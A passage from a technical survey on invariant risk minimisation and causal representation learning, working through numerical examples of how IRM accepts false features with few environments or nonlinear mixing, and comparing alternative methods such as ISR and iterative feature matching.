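Theorem 2 shows that, even when m is linear, considering only linear final steps does not force Ψ to be linear. When Y = Z₁ + ε, for example, the representation (Z₁, Z₂³) works just as well as (Z₁, Z₂), because the final step uses only the first coordinate. If Ψ had to be linear, the remaining ambiguity would be much smaller, and other methods could try to remove it.

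The same happens when Y depends on both variables. Let Y = Z₁ + Z₂ + ε and define

Ẑ₁ = [(Z₁ + Z₂) + (Z₁ − Z₂)³]/2

Ẑ₂ = [(Z₁ + Z₂) − (Z₁ − Z₂)³]/2

The cubes cancel in the sum, so Ẑ₁ + Ẑ₂ = Z₁ + Z₂ and the final step remains linear, but Ẑ₁ and Ẑ₂ are nonlinear mixtures of the true variables. A linear mechanism restricts the representation only in the one direction that affects the prediction and leaves the other d − 1 directions unrestricted. Bing and colleagues note that an outcome with at least d components could restrict every direction. Existing results would then identify the latent variables, but without using invariance.

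Both theorems concern what one can learn from the robust prediction problem. They do not rule out using other information, such as how the distribution of X changes between environments. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng and Xie (2026) use these changes to recover latent variables up to minor ambiguities.

### Identifying the latent variables and predicting robustly

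Good prediction does not require identifying the latent variables. Bing and colleagues say that their impossibility result does not rule out robust prediction, because it depends only on the composition m ∘ f⁻¹. An analyst who averages W₁ and W₂ has the causal predictor, even if she does not know that the second latent variable is X₂ rather than its cube.

The more serious obstacle is the limited number and variety of environments. Lemma 2 compares predictors under every possible do-intervention on the latent variables, but an analyst has data from only a few environments. Several functions of the data may therefore satisfy the same invariance condition in the training environments but differ in other environments.

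This can happen even in the mixed example. Among single linear combinations of W₁ and W₂, only multiples of their sum have both the same coefficient and the same residual variance in the two environments. But if the noise in Y may vary between environments, the analyst can't require equal residual variances. Requiring only equal coefficients, as invariant risk minimisation does in this linear setting, leaves two more candidates. One of them is the predictor

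−0.44X₁ + 0.62X₂,

which is about 0.09W₁ − 0.53W₂ in terms of the data. It is the best multiple of its own linear combination in both environments, so by this criterion it is just as invariant as X₁. It also fits the training data better:

| Environment | Risk of −0.44X₁ + 0.62X₂ | Risk of X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Training: a = 1, Var X₁ = 1 | 1.21 | 1 |
| Training: a = 2, Var X₁ = 4 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Training average | 0.91 | 1 |
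| Test: a = −1, Var X₁ = 1 | 7.23 | 1 |

A method that picks the candidate with the highest average accuracy would choose the wrong one. Including the environment with a = −1 in training would have ruled out both extra candidates, because their coefficients change there. This would have solved the problem without identifying X₂.

Nonlinear mixing makes the shortage of environments worse. If the covariates were measured, an analyst could extrapolate beyond the training range by assuming a linear mechanism. But as Bing and colleagues point out, m ∘ f⁻¹ is generally nonlinear even if m is linear. Suppose Y = Z + ε and a sensor records X = e^Z. If Z lies between 0 and 1 in training, the analyst can learn that the best prediction of Y is log X for X between 1 and 2.72. At Z = 3, X is 20.1. Extending the learned curve in a straight line from its endpoint gives a prediction of 7.4, whereas linear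 extrapolation in Z would give the correct prediction of 3.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which such extrapolation is unnecessary. In its model, the invariant features determine the distribution of Y, and the environmental features contain no further information about it. Together, the training environments must contain every value of the invariant features. If they also contain every combination of invariant and environmental features, a predictor that is optimal in all of them is optimal in every other environment. To meet this second condition in the cow and camel example, the training photographs must already include cows on beaches. Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot verify sufficient conditions of this kind with only a few training environments.

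Even full coverage would not be enough in the running example, where X₂ contains information about N_Y. The relation between X₂ and Y would also have to vary across the environments.

### What the assumptions contribute

Injectivity ensures that the composed predictor exists. Suppose the sensor's second channel breaks, so only W₁ = X₁ + X₂ remains. The settings (X₁, X₂) = (3, 0) and (0, 3) then produce the same reading, but the correct predictions are 3 and 0. If interventions can set X₁ and X₂ to any values, every function of W₁ has unbounded worst-case risk. If X₁ always stays between −3 and 3 while X₂ can take any value, always predicting 0 minimises the worst-case risk, which is then 10.

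Prediction does not require full injectivity, though. Vuong and colleagues allow two values of the invariant features to produce the same data as long as Y has the same distribution for both. The linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires only the invariant features to be recoverable from the data. An image may therefore omit details of the landscape, or even of the animal, if they make no difference to the label.

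The assumption that f is fixed is just as important. Lu and colleagues argue that without it, nobody could infer the latent variables in an unseen environment. One can keep f fixed even when the camera changes by treating the camera's properties as additional latent variables that f takes as input. Those properties must then vary across the training data, which requires more environments.

Bing and colleagues also need to observe Y without any mixing. If hospitals record the severity of an illness by different rules, the recorded outcome depends on the rules as well as the illness. The relation between the latent causes and the recorded outcome can therefore differ between hospitals even if the biology is the same, in which case m ∘ f⁻¹ for one hospital is wrong for another.

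The running example violates the assumption that Y causes no latent variable, because Y affects X₂. Lemma 2 still holds, because a do-intervention on all the latent variables removes any arrow from Y to them. Weaker interventions leave the arrow from Y to X₂ in place, so a predictor that uses X₂ can still beat the causal one.

In some models, it is unclear whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the label Y is 1 or −1, and the invariant features are Gaussian with a mean that depends on Y. The log-odds of Y are then a linear function of these features, as in a logistic regression where the features cause Y, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the two directions are indistinguishable. They also hold the frequency of each label fixed across environments. If the share of positive cases rose from 10% to 50%, the intercept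 of the log-odds would rise by about 2.2, and the distribution of Y given the features would no longer be invariant.

### When an invariant representation gives a robust predictor

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, show that a predictor can fail in a new environment even if its representation contains no information about the environmental features. Whether it fails depends on how the data are generated.

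The leading example is a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels. The model's performance differed considerably among 11 clinics in Thailand, and possible causes included the lighting, the condition of the cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. These factors affect the photograph but do not cause the disease, though they can still be associated with it, for instance if staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight.

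Wang and Veitch formalise this with a hidden variable U that affects both Y and the environmental features. Only the distribution of U changes between environments, and every causal mechanism remains the same. They define the invariant part of X as the part that would have been the same if the environmental features had taken other values. In the example, this part includes visible damage to the blood vessels but not the brightness of the photograph. They prove that exactly three families of causal graph are compatible with this kind of shift. Each family implies a different statistical property of a representation that uses only the invariant part.

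| Structure | Example | What is the same in every environment | Is the predictor robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded descendant | Disease status from medical tests, with confounding by demographics that varies between hospitals | Distribution of Y given the representation | Yes |
| Anti-causal | Retinopathy from photographs | Distribution of the representation given Y | Yes, apart from changes in how common each value of Y is |
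| Confounded outcome | Whether readers find a product review helpful | Distribution of the representation | No guarantee |

Confounded-descendant problems most closely match the theory for measured causes. In these problems, the invariant part of X consists of the direct causes of Y, and the best predictor of Y from that part is the same in every environment.

In anti-causal problems, Y affects the data. A fixed classifier's error rates among sick and healthy patients stay the same, but the proportion who are sick can change. If a classifier misses 40% of retinopathy cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients, its overall error is 8.5% when a tenth of patients have the disease and 12% when a fifth do. More generally, the risk can grow by no more than the largest factor by which any value of Y becomes more common, which is 2 in this example. Wang and Veitch think such changes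 are often limited in practice, so an invariant representation will often lead to robust predictions.

The review example has a confounded outcome. Upbeat reviewers write differently, and upbeat readers may be more generous with their votes, by an amount that differs between books and electronics. Here U affects Y directly, so the relation between the invariant part and Y can change in any way. For example, let R be the invariant part and Y = UR + N_Y, where R and N_Y are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If U = 1 in training and U = −1 at test time, an analyst who has recovered R perfectly will use R as the prediction of Y and have a test risk of 5, while always predicting 0 has a risk of 2. Perfect knowledge of the representation therefore does not solve the problem of a hidden cause that shifts. Further assumptions, such as an additive effect of U, can help.

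The three properties in the table also conflict as training objectives. In the mixed example, the first property leads to (W₁ + W₂)/2. The only linear combination of W₁ and W₂ with the same distribution in both environments is 0, because every other combination has a higher variance in the second environment. Requiring the same distribution given Y also leaves only 0, so enforcing either of these two requirements would discard everything useful. Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong requirement may even increase a model's dependence on the environmental features.

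Data augmentation avoids having to choose between the three structures. It adds altered copies of the training examples, such as brighter and darker versions of each photograph. If the alterations change only environmental features and cover all their possible values, then training the representation to be identical for all copies of an example recovers the best predictor that ignores those features, whichever structure applies. But one has to know which features are environmental. In bird classification, for example, changing the colours may change the species shown.

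Behnam and Wang (2026, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*) instead try to infer the structure from data. Their method measures how far a representation violates each of the three properties, and gradually puts more weight on the one that the representation can satisfy while still predicting Y. It recovered the correct structure in synthetic and partly synthetic data. It too needs sufficiently diverse training environments, because the distributions of X, of X given Y and of Y given X must all vary between them. Even if the method correctly detects a confounded outcome, no fixed predictor is guaranteed to work in the next environment.

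## Invariant risk minimization under linear mixing

In the mixed version of the running example, the causal predictor is the average of the two columns, so a method that only selects columns cannot find it. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for data of this kind. IRM looks for features (functions of the data) for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. In the cow and camel example, the best weight for a green background differs between countries, so features that include the background should fail this requirement.

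### The objective and the penalty

Let Φ be the function that computes the features and w the classifier applied to them (or the regression function, if Y is a number). IRM solves the problem

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the constraint that, in every training environment e, no other classifier w′ has a lower risk Rₑ(w′ ∘ Φ).

For squared loss, the constraint means that the average of Y given the features is the same in every environment wherever the feature values overlap, though the spread of Y around that average may change. Arjovsky and colleagues chose this weaker form of invariance because the amount of noise in Y often varies in real problems without affecting the best prediction.

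The constraint is hard to enforce, since checking it requires solving another minimisation problem in each environment. One could instead penalise the distance between w and each environment's least-squares coefficients, but this distance is discontinuous at the desired solution. Suppose the features are X₁ and cX₂, where c is tiny. Least squares compensates with a huge coefficient on cX₂, which drops to 0 only when c is exactly 0.

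Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a derivative. As the final step can be fixed in advance, they set it to multiplication by 1, so that Φ is the whole predictor. Their practical objective, IRMv1, is to minimise

Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ [d/ds Rₑ(sΦ) at s = 1]² }.

The derivative is 0 if multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would not reduce the risk. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger λ puts more weight on invariance. For squared loss, the derivative is 0 exactly when

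E[Φ(X)²] = E[Φ(X)Y].

Always predicting 0 satisfies this condition in every environment, so only the first term of the objective discourages that useless solution.

### IRM on the mixed running example

The analyst again sees only W₁ = X₁ + X₂ and W₂ = X₁ − X₂, in the same two environments (a = 1 and Var X₁ = 1, then a = 2 and Var X₁ = 4). Any linear combination of W₁ and W₂ is also a linear combination pX₁ + qX₂ of the latent variables. The penalty is 0 in both environments if

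p² + 2pq + 3q² = p + 2q

4p² + 16pq + 21q² = 4p + 10q.

Each equation describes an ellipse through the origin. To find where the ellipses meet, consider the feature X₁ + cX₂. Its best coefficient for predicting Y is (1 + 2c)/(1 + 2c + 3c²) in the first environment and (4 + 10c)/(4 + 16c + 21c²) in the second. These are equal if

c(4c² + 7c + 2) = 0,

so c is 0, −0.36 or −1.39. Together with the origin, this gives four predictors.

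| Predictor | In terms of the data | Average training risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| X₁ | 0.50W₁ + 0.50W₂ | 1 |
| 0.42X₁ − 0.15X₂ | 0.13W₁ + 0.29W₂ | 3.36 |
| −0.44X₁ + 0.62X₂ | 0.09W₁ − 0.53W₂ | 0.911 |

IRM selects the last one, which is −0.443 times the feature X₁ − 1.39X₂. This is the false predictor from the previous section, whose risk rises to 7.23 in a later environment with a = −1 and Var X₁ = 1. Pooled regression, the ordinary training that IRM was meant to improve on, gives 0.31X₁ + 0.38X₂ when fitted to the same two training environments, and its risk in the later environment is 3.22.

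IRM accepts the false feature because there are only two environments, not because of the penalty. All the variables are Gaussian, so the average of Y given the false feature is −0.443 times that feature in both environments, and the original constraint accepts it too. A third environment with a = 0 and Var X₁ = 1 would rule it out, because the best coefficient on the false feature there is 0.34. It would also rule out the predictor with c = −0.36. A test for equal residual variances would have rejected the false feature with only two environments, but IRM cannot use such a test because it allows the noise in Y to change between environments.

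Arjovsky and colleagues give a sufficient number of environments for linear regression on scrambled data. If Φ is a matrix of rank r applied to d columns, and its predictor is invariant in roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, the predictor is invariant in all environments. For the mixed example, with d = 2 and r = 1, the formula gives 3. This number can be higher than needed. In their simulations with 20 columns, IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than pooled regression or invariant causal prediction with only three environments.

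Rosenfeld and colleagues object that nothing in the objective controls the rank of Φ. For images, which have many more pixels than relevant features, the formula also requires a number of environments on the order of the number of pixels, and it does not show what happens with fewer environments.

### A threshold for classification

Rosenfeld and colleagues answer that question for the following model. The label Y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given Y, the latent variables are independent Gaussians:

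- The d_c invariant features Z_c have mean Yμ_c and variance σ_c² each.
- The d_e environmental features Z_e have mean Yμ_e and variance σ_e² each.

Only μ_e and σ_e differ between environments. The data are X = f(Z_c, Z_e), where f is injective. The best predictor that uses only the invariant features computes the log-odds of Y = 1 as

2μ_c·Z_c/σ_c² + log(η/(1 − η)).

Theorem 5.1 assumes that f is linear and that data from each of E environments are unlimited. If E is at most d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some linear features satisfy the IRM constraint, depend on Z_e, and have lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM returns a predictor that uses environmental features. If E is greater than d_e and the environments meet certain non-degeneracy conditions, all linear features that satisfy the constraint with a nonzero classifier depend only on Z_c, and IRM returns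 the best invariant predictor.

The false solution comes from a simple property of Gaussians. If a feature has mean Ym and variance s², the log-odds of Y rise by 2m/s² for each unit of the feature. The mean and the variance can both change between environments, and the best classifier will stay the same as long as their ratio does. One therefore looks for a direction p of length 1 such that

p·μ_e = σ_e²μ̃ in every environment,

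where μ̃ is a constant. This gives E linear equations in d_e unknowns. They have a solution if E is at most d_e and the means are linearly independent.

For example, suppose there are two environmental features. In the first environment their means are (1, 0.5)Y and their variances are 1, and in the second their means are (0, 2.5)Y and their variances are 2. Weighting them by p = (0.6, 0.8) gives a feature F with mean Y and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2Y and variance 2 in the second. The best classifier multiplies F by 2 in both environments. Suppose also that there is one invariant feature with mean 0.5Y and variance 1, and that the labels are balanced. The table shows each predictor's accuracy, in percent, in training and after the environmental means change sign.

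| Features used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 1, signs reversed | Environment 2, signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Invariant feature and F | 87% | 93% | 25% | 12% |
| F only | 84% | 92% | 16% | 8% |

The second row is the false solution of Theorem 5.1. It must perform better than the first row in training because it has all of the first row's information and more.

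Theorem 5.3 covers predictors that, like the one in the last row, drop the invariant features. When E is at most d_e, such a predictor satisfies the constraint and makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every environment where σ_eμ̃ is greater than ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, provided the labels are not too unbalanced. In the example, σ_eμ̃ is 1 and 1.41, both greater than ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, which is 0.5. IRM can thus accept a predictor that relies on entirely the wrong features. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked a few small cases numerically and found that the condition often held until the number of environments was on the order of d_e − d_c.

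For the other half of Theorem 5.1, write the features as AZ_c + BZ_e and let β be the classifier. If β is optimal in environment e, then

σ_e²BBᵀβ − 2Bμ_e = 2Aμ_c − σ_c²AAᵀβ.

The right-hand side is the same in every environment. With enough environments, the vectors μ_e are linearly dependent, and each way of writing one as a combination of the others gives an equation linking BBᵀβ to the right-hand side. If two of these equations conflict, BBᵀβ and the right-hand side must both be 0. Then Bμ_e = 0 for every e, and because the means span the space of environmental features, B = 0.

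The published threshold is slightly too low, however. With exactly d_e + 1 environments in general position, the means satisfy only one linear relation, so no two equations can conflict and the non-degeneracy conditions cannot hold. IRM can then fail. Suppose one invariant feature has mean 3Y and variance 1, and one environmental feature has mean Y and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 3Y and variance 2 in the second. The sum of the two features has mean 4Y and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 6Y and variance 3 in the second. The coefficient of Y in the mean is twice the variance in both, so the sum satisfies IRM's invariance constraint even though there are more environments than environmental features. With balanced labels, the sum has an average error rate of 0.130%, compared with 0.135% for the invariant feature alone. The proof works with d_e + 2 or more environments.

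The mixed running example also has two environments and one environmental variable, but Theorem 5.1 does not apply to it. The example is a regression problem, and Var X₁ changes across environments, whereas the theorem requires the joint distribution of the label and the invariant features to stay fixed.

Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated their model with d_e = 6. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental features made almost perfect accuracy possible in training. With up to six environments, IRM mostly behaved like ordinary training and failed when the environmental means changed sign. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. False solutions remain possible with seven environments, but they caused no visible trouble in these runs. IRM needed careful tuning of λ and the learning rate to work at all, and otherwise often collapsed to the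 ordinary solution.

The number of environments required is a serious obstacle in practice. A study might have data from ten hospitals, but the scanners, staff and patients could easily differ in more than ten ways that affect an image. Even having more environments than features may not be enough if f is nonlinear, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a separate negative result for that case.

### Features that the penalty wrongly accepts

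*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the penalty itself causes the failure. Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is Y with its sign flipped 10% of the time. X₂ is Y with its sign flipped at a rate β, which is 20% in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test time. X₁ could be the shape of a handwritten digit and X₂ its colour.

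The table compares ordinary training with two versions of IRM. The full version allows any function as the final step, and the linear version corresponds to IRMv1 with an infinitely large λ. Predictions for the opposite inputs have the opposite sign. The loss is half the squared error.

| Method | Prediction if X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | Prediction if X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
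|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM depends on the colour even more than ordinary training does, although the digit is the better signal in both training environments. To see why, let u and v be the predictions in the two columns. The penalty is 0 if

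u²(0.9 − 0.8β) + v²(0.1 + 0.8β) = u(0.9 − β) + v(β − 0.1).

Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so if they agree for two values of β, they agree for all. Adding more environments of this kind therefore cannot rule out a false solution. Besides u = v, the equation allows solutions with u + v = 1.25, and linear IRM returns one of these.

Its predictions are not invariant in the ordinary sense. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, the average of Y is 0.38 at β = 0.2, 0.50 at β = 0.25 and 0.98 at β = 0.9. A final step flexible enough to adjust this prediction separately would reveal the difference. The penalty misses this difference because it only tests whether multiplying all the predictions by the same factor would improve them, and the errors in the two columns offset each other.

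Adding another environment, which was the remedy for the mixed running example, helps here only if it changes which solution has the lowest average loss. Linear IRM chooses correctly if the average of β across the training environments lies between 0.29 and 0.71. Increasing λ makes the result worse, because it moves the solution away from that of ordinary training and towards the false one. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these error rates, the damage was smaller than the theory predicts, and IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training.

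Even full IRM can choose badly when several invariant predictors exist. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are both invariant. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second, whose worst-case loss is about 0.50. Invariance fixes the relation between a feature and Y but not how much the feature varies, so an invariant feature can become less informative.

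Sampling error can make linear IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which it finds the right predictor and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. The only remaining solution was to always predict 0. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates such discrepancies, but there is no principled way to choose λ.

Because the penalty is not convex, the result also depends on the optimiser. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two methods of optimising IRMv1 on a small regression problem. One gave a test risk of 1.00 and the other 0.62, while the ideal predictor had a risk of 0.46.

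Kamath and colleagues also show when a few environments are enough. If X and Y have finitely many values and their probabilities are analytic functions of a parameter such as β, then almost any two training environments determine the predictors that full IRM accepts across the whole family. An analytic function is determined everywhere by its values on a small interval. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many environments may not suffice, because the distributions can change in a new way outside the training range. Guarantees from a few environments therefore depend on a strong assumption about how the unseen environments relate to them.

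### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM does not use all the information in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model. The distribution of the invariant features given Y is the same in every environment, so any differences between environments in the distribution of X given Y must come from the environmental features.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use this to remove the environmental features directly. With linear mixing, X = AZ_c + BZ_e, so the mean of X among positive cases is Aμ_c + Bμ_e. Their algorithm ISR-Mean has four steps:

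1. Compute this mean in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which the means differ, using principal component analysis. The term Aμ_c is the same everywhere, so these directions belong to the environmental features.
3. Project the data onto the directions in which the means do not differ.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the projected data.

With d_e + 1 environments in general position, the differences span all the environmental directions, and ISR-Mean returns the best invariant predictor. In the example where IRM accepts the sum of two features, the means among positive cases are (3, 1) and (3, 3). These differ only in the environmental feature, so ISR-Mean discards that feature and succeeds with the same two environments. It also avoids the non-convex optimisation that makes IRM unstable.

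A second algorithm, ISR-Cov, uses covariances and needs only two environments, however large d_e is. Given Y, the covariance matrix of X is σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ. Subtracting one environment's matrix from the other's leaves a multiple of BBᵀ, which reveals every environmental direction. This works because the model assumes that all environmental features share the same variance, and that this variance differs between the two environments. If only one feature's variance changed, the difference would reveal only that feature's direction.

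*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends the approach to labels with k classes. Each class provides its own set of means, so the number of environments needed falls to about d_e/k + 1, where d_e is the number of environmental features. With 100 environmental features and 10 classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The regression version needs d_e + 1.

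In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) allow more general covariances, where the covariance matrix of the environmental features in each environment is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one. They prove that ordinary training and IRM can still fail with d_e or fewer environments. For IRM, they again look for points where ellipsoids intersect. The origin is always one, and the number of intersections is almost always even, so there must be another, which gives a false feature.

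Their own algorithm divides the environments into separate groups and uses one group per round. In each round it finds the largest set of directions for which the second moments of the features given Y match across the group, and discards the rest. Some environmental features may match by chance in one group, but are unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes about half of the remaining environmental features, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d_e. With 1,000 environmental features, about ten rounds would be enough. The algorithm needs the number of invariant features as an input, so that it can stop when only those features remain.

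Chen and colleagues admit that a simpler method would need only a constant number of environments in their model, but call that method extremely brittle. They aimed to explain why matching feature distributions, which is common in practice, can work. In simulations with 32 environmental features and 3 to 15 environments, their algorithm had the highest test accuracy of the methods they compared, including ordinary training and IRM.

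These methods need fewer environments because they make the stronger assumption that the distribution of the invariant features given Y, or at least its mean or covariance, is the same in every environment. This suits photographs of a disease whose visible signs are the same everywhere, but not the mixed running example, where matching distributions given Y discards even the cause X₁.

### Environments drawn at random

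The guarantees above require the training environments to differ enough to exclude every false feature. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) replaces this condition with the assumption that training and test environments are independent draws from the same distribution over interventions on a linear structural causal model. Features count as approximately invariant if the gradient of the risk with respect to a fixed final step is at most ε in every environment.

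With n covariates and on the order of

(n⁴ + log(1/δ))/δ′

training environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a new environment, the probability is at most δ′ that any features that were approximately invariant in training fail to be so there. The proof treats each set of features as a classifier of environments, which labels an environment 1 if the features are approximately invariant in it. These classifiers are half-spaces in a space with (n + 1)⁴ dimensions, and a standard result from learning theory gives the number of examples needed.

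A chain of variables illustrates the advantage of a probabilistic guarantee over certainty. X₁ is always 1, and each later variable up to Xₙ copies the one before it, except that an intervention sets it to 0 with probability one half. The outcome depends on Xₙ. Only an environment with no interventions, which occurs with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, reveals that X₁ is not an invariant predictor. An analyst therefore needs exponentially many environments in n to be sure of excluding X₁. The probabilistic guarantee needs far fewer, because a new environment is equally unlikely to have no interventions.

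With n = 10 and δ′ = 0.1, the formula still requires about 100,000 environments, before any constant factor. If the interventions act only on k known variables, by setting their values, k⁴ replaces n⁴. In a simulation with seven variables and interventions on three of them, Parulekar and colleagues found that most subsets that were approximately invariant across only 3 to 20 sampled environments remained so in most new ones. Fewer subsets did so when the test interventions came from a different distribution.

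The bound on the number of environments also holds when the data are a linear mixture of the variables, even if some variables are latent. The accompanying bound on the sample size per environment assumes that the variables are observed directly. However, the n⁴ count applies to features that select and rescale observed columns. In the mixed running example, the only such feature that is invariant in both environments uses no columns, so the theorem does not help find (W₁ + W₂)/2. The theorem also guarantees only that invariance will persist, not that the risk will be low, and the distribution may almost never produce a worst-case environment.

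## Nonlinear mixing, and whether anything beats pooled training

IRM can succeed under linear mixing because linear features have a fixed number of coefficients, and each new environment adds equations those coefficients must satisfy. If the mixing function f is nonlinear, linear features generally cannot undo it, so IRM has to search over nonlinear features, which have no fixed number of coefficients. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that, in this case, each environment does not use up a degree of freedom.

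### Nonlinear features that fit every training environment

A small version of their classification model shows what goes wrong. Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the single environmental feature Z_e has mean μ_e·Y and variance 1. The three training environments have μ_e = 1, 2 and 3. For linear features, any two of these environments would rule out Z_e.

Guessing Y from the sign of Z_e is right 84%, 98% and 99.9% of the time in the three environments, so the guess is not an invariant feature. Reversing the guess whenever the size of Z_e is between about 2.29 and 2.92 lowers accuracy more when the mean is 2 or 3, because values in this range are more common there. The new guess is right 77% of the time in all three environments, so the best classifier that uses it is the same in each.

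Suppose there is also an invariant feature with mean Y and variance 1, which on its own gives 84% accuracy. Adding the guess raises this to 88% in every training environment, so IRM would select the pair even if it could enforce its constraint exactly. If the environmental means later change sign, the pair's accuracy falls to 72%.

A fourth environment would add one more equation, but the guess can also switch at one more point. Lyapunov's theorem on the range of vector measures implies that an informative feature of this kind exists for any finite number of environments with different means, unless one environment exactly reverses another.

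### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues describes a different failure, which exploits the regions where there are hardly any training data. The mixing function can be any injective function. In the simpler version of the theorem, the d_e environmental features have variance 1 in every environment. The false predictor works as follows:

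1. Choose a number ε greater than 1. In the space of environmental features, draw a ball of radius √(εd_e) around each training mean μ_e and around its mirror image −μ_e, which is the mean when Y = −1.
2. If a data point falls inside any ball, keep its invariant features and replace its environmental features by 0.
3. If it falls outside all the balls, keep both kinds of features.
4. Apply one linear classifier everywhere. Its weights on the invariant features are those of the best invariant predictor, and its weights on the environmental features are those that ERM would choose.

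Inside the balls this is the best invariant predictor, and outside them it is the ERM predictor.

In high dimensions, nearly all the points of a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean. For d_e = 100 that distance is about 10 units, and with ε = 2 the balls have a radius of 14.1. The fraction of training points outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8) = exp(−12.5),

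or about 4 in a million.

The points outside the balls barely affect the penalty, which is the squared length of the gradient of the risk with respect to the classifier's weights. Inside the balls the environmental features are 0, so changing their weights has no effect, and the weights on the invariant features are already optimal. Only the points outside contribute, so the gradient is roughly proportional to p and the penalty to p². If the environmental means have length 10, the bound in the proof is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The best invariant predictor has a penalty of exactly 0, but it lacks whatever advantage ERM has on the points outside the balls. That advantage is proportional to p, not p². For any fixed penalty weight λ, the false predictor therefore has a lower penalised risk than the best invariant predictor once d_e is large enough, provided that ERM does better on those points.

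A different penalty doesn't help. Risk extrapolation, for example, penalises the variance of the risk across environments. The false predictor disagrees with the invariant one on at most a fraction p of the training points, so its error rates differ between environments by at most p, and their variance is at most p²/4.

### What happens in a distant environment

Suppose the test mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e away from every training mean and every mirror image. The false predictor then matches ERM on all but a fraction q of the test points, where

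q = 2E · exp(−δ²)/(δ√π)

and E is the number of training environments. With five environments and δ = 3, the required distance is 44 units and q is 0.0002, so the two predictors agree on more than 99.9% of test points.

The proof encloses each ball in a half-space that touches it on the side facing the test mean, and bounds the probability that a test point falls in the half-space. Rosenfeld and colleagues take the spread of the test points in that direction to be √d_e, although it is only 1. The result still holds, but about 18 units would be enough for 99.9%, far fewer than the 44 they use. Even an ordinary new environment can fall outside the balls. If the coordinates of the environmental means are independent standard Gaussians, two environments are typically about 14 units apart. A typical point from a new environment is then about 17 units from each training mean, beyond the radius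 of 14.1.

Matching ERM is harmful only if ERM itself fails. For the result that the error rate exceeds 0.975 − q, the theorem adds three conditions:

- ERM's weights on the environmental features are useful in every training environment. Formally, there is a γ below 1 such that the product of these weights with μ_e is at least (1 − γ) · 2‖μ_e‖² for every e.
- The test mean is a reversed combination of the training means, −Σ α_eμ_e.
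- The reversal is strong enough, meaning that Σ α_e‖μ_e‖² is at least (‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + |β₀|/2 + σ_ERM)/(1 − γ). Here μ_c and σ_c describe the invariant features, β₀ is the log-odds of a positive label, and σ_ERM is the standard deviation of ERM's score given the label.

Together these put the average score of a positive case at least two standard deviations below 0, so ERM mislabels a positive case with probability at least 0.977. The same bound holds for negative cases.

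The distance is needed even when the correlations are reversed, because there are also balls around the mirror images. Suppose the labels are balanced, the invariant features have ‖μ_c‖/σ_c = 1, and all five training means lie close to a vector m of length 3. The table shows approximate accuracies.

| Test environment | Invariant predictor | ERM | False predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean m, as in training | 84% | 99.9% | 84% |
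| Mean −m | 84% | 0.6% | 84% |
| Mean −m, plus 44 units in directions without signal in training | 84% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

In the second row, the false predictor withstands the kind of reversal that researchers often use to test IRM. The third row does not strictly meet the theorem's second condition, but the same calculation applies. This row could describe photographs from a very different camera in which the background has the opposite relation to the animal.

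Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the failure would not occur if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments. They argue that ERM, or training for the worst case, should then do just as well as IRM. This seems right for worst-case training but is less clear for ERM, which favours the majority if the environments are unbalanced.

### Whether training would find the false predictor

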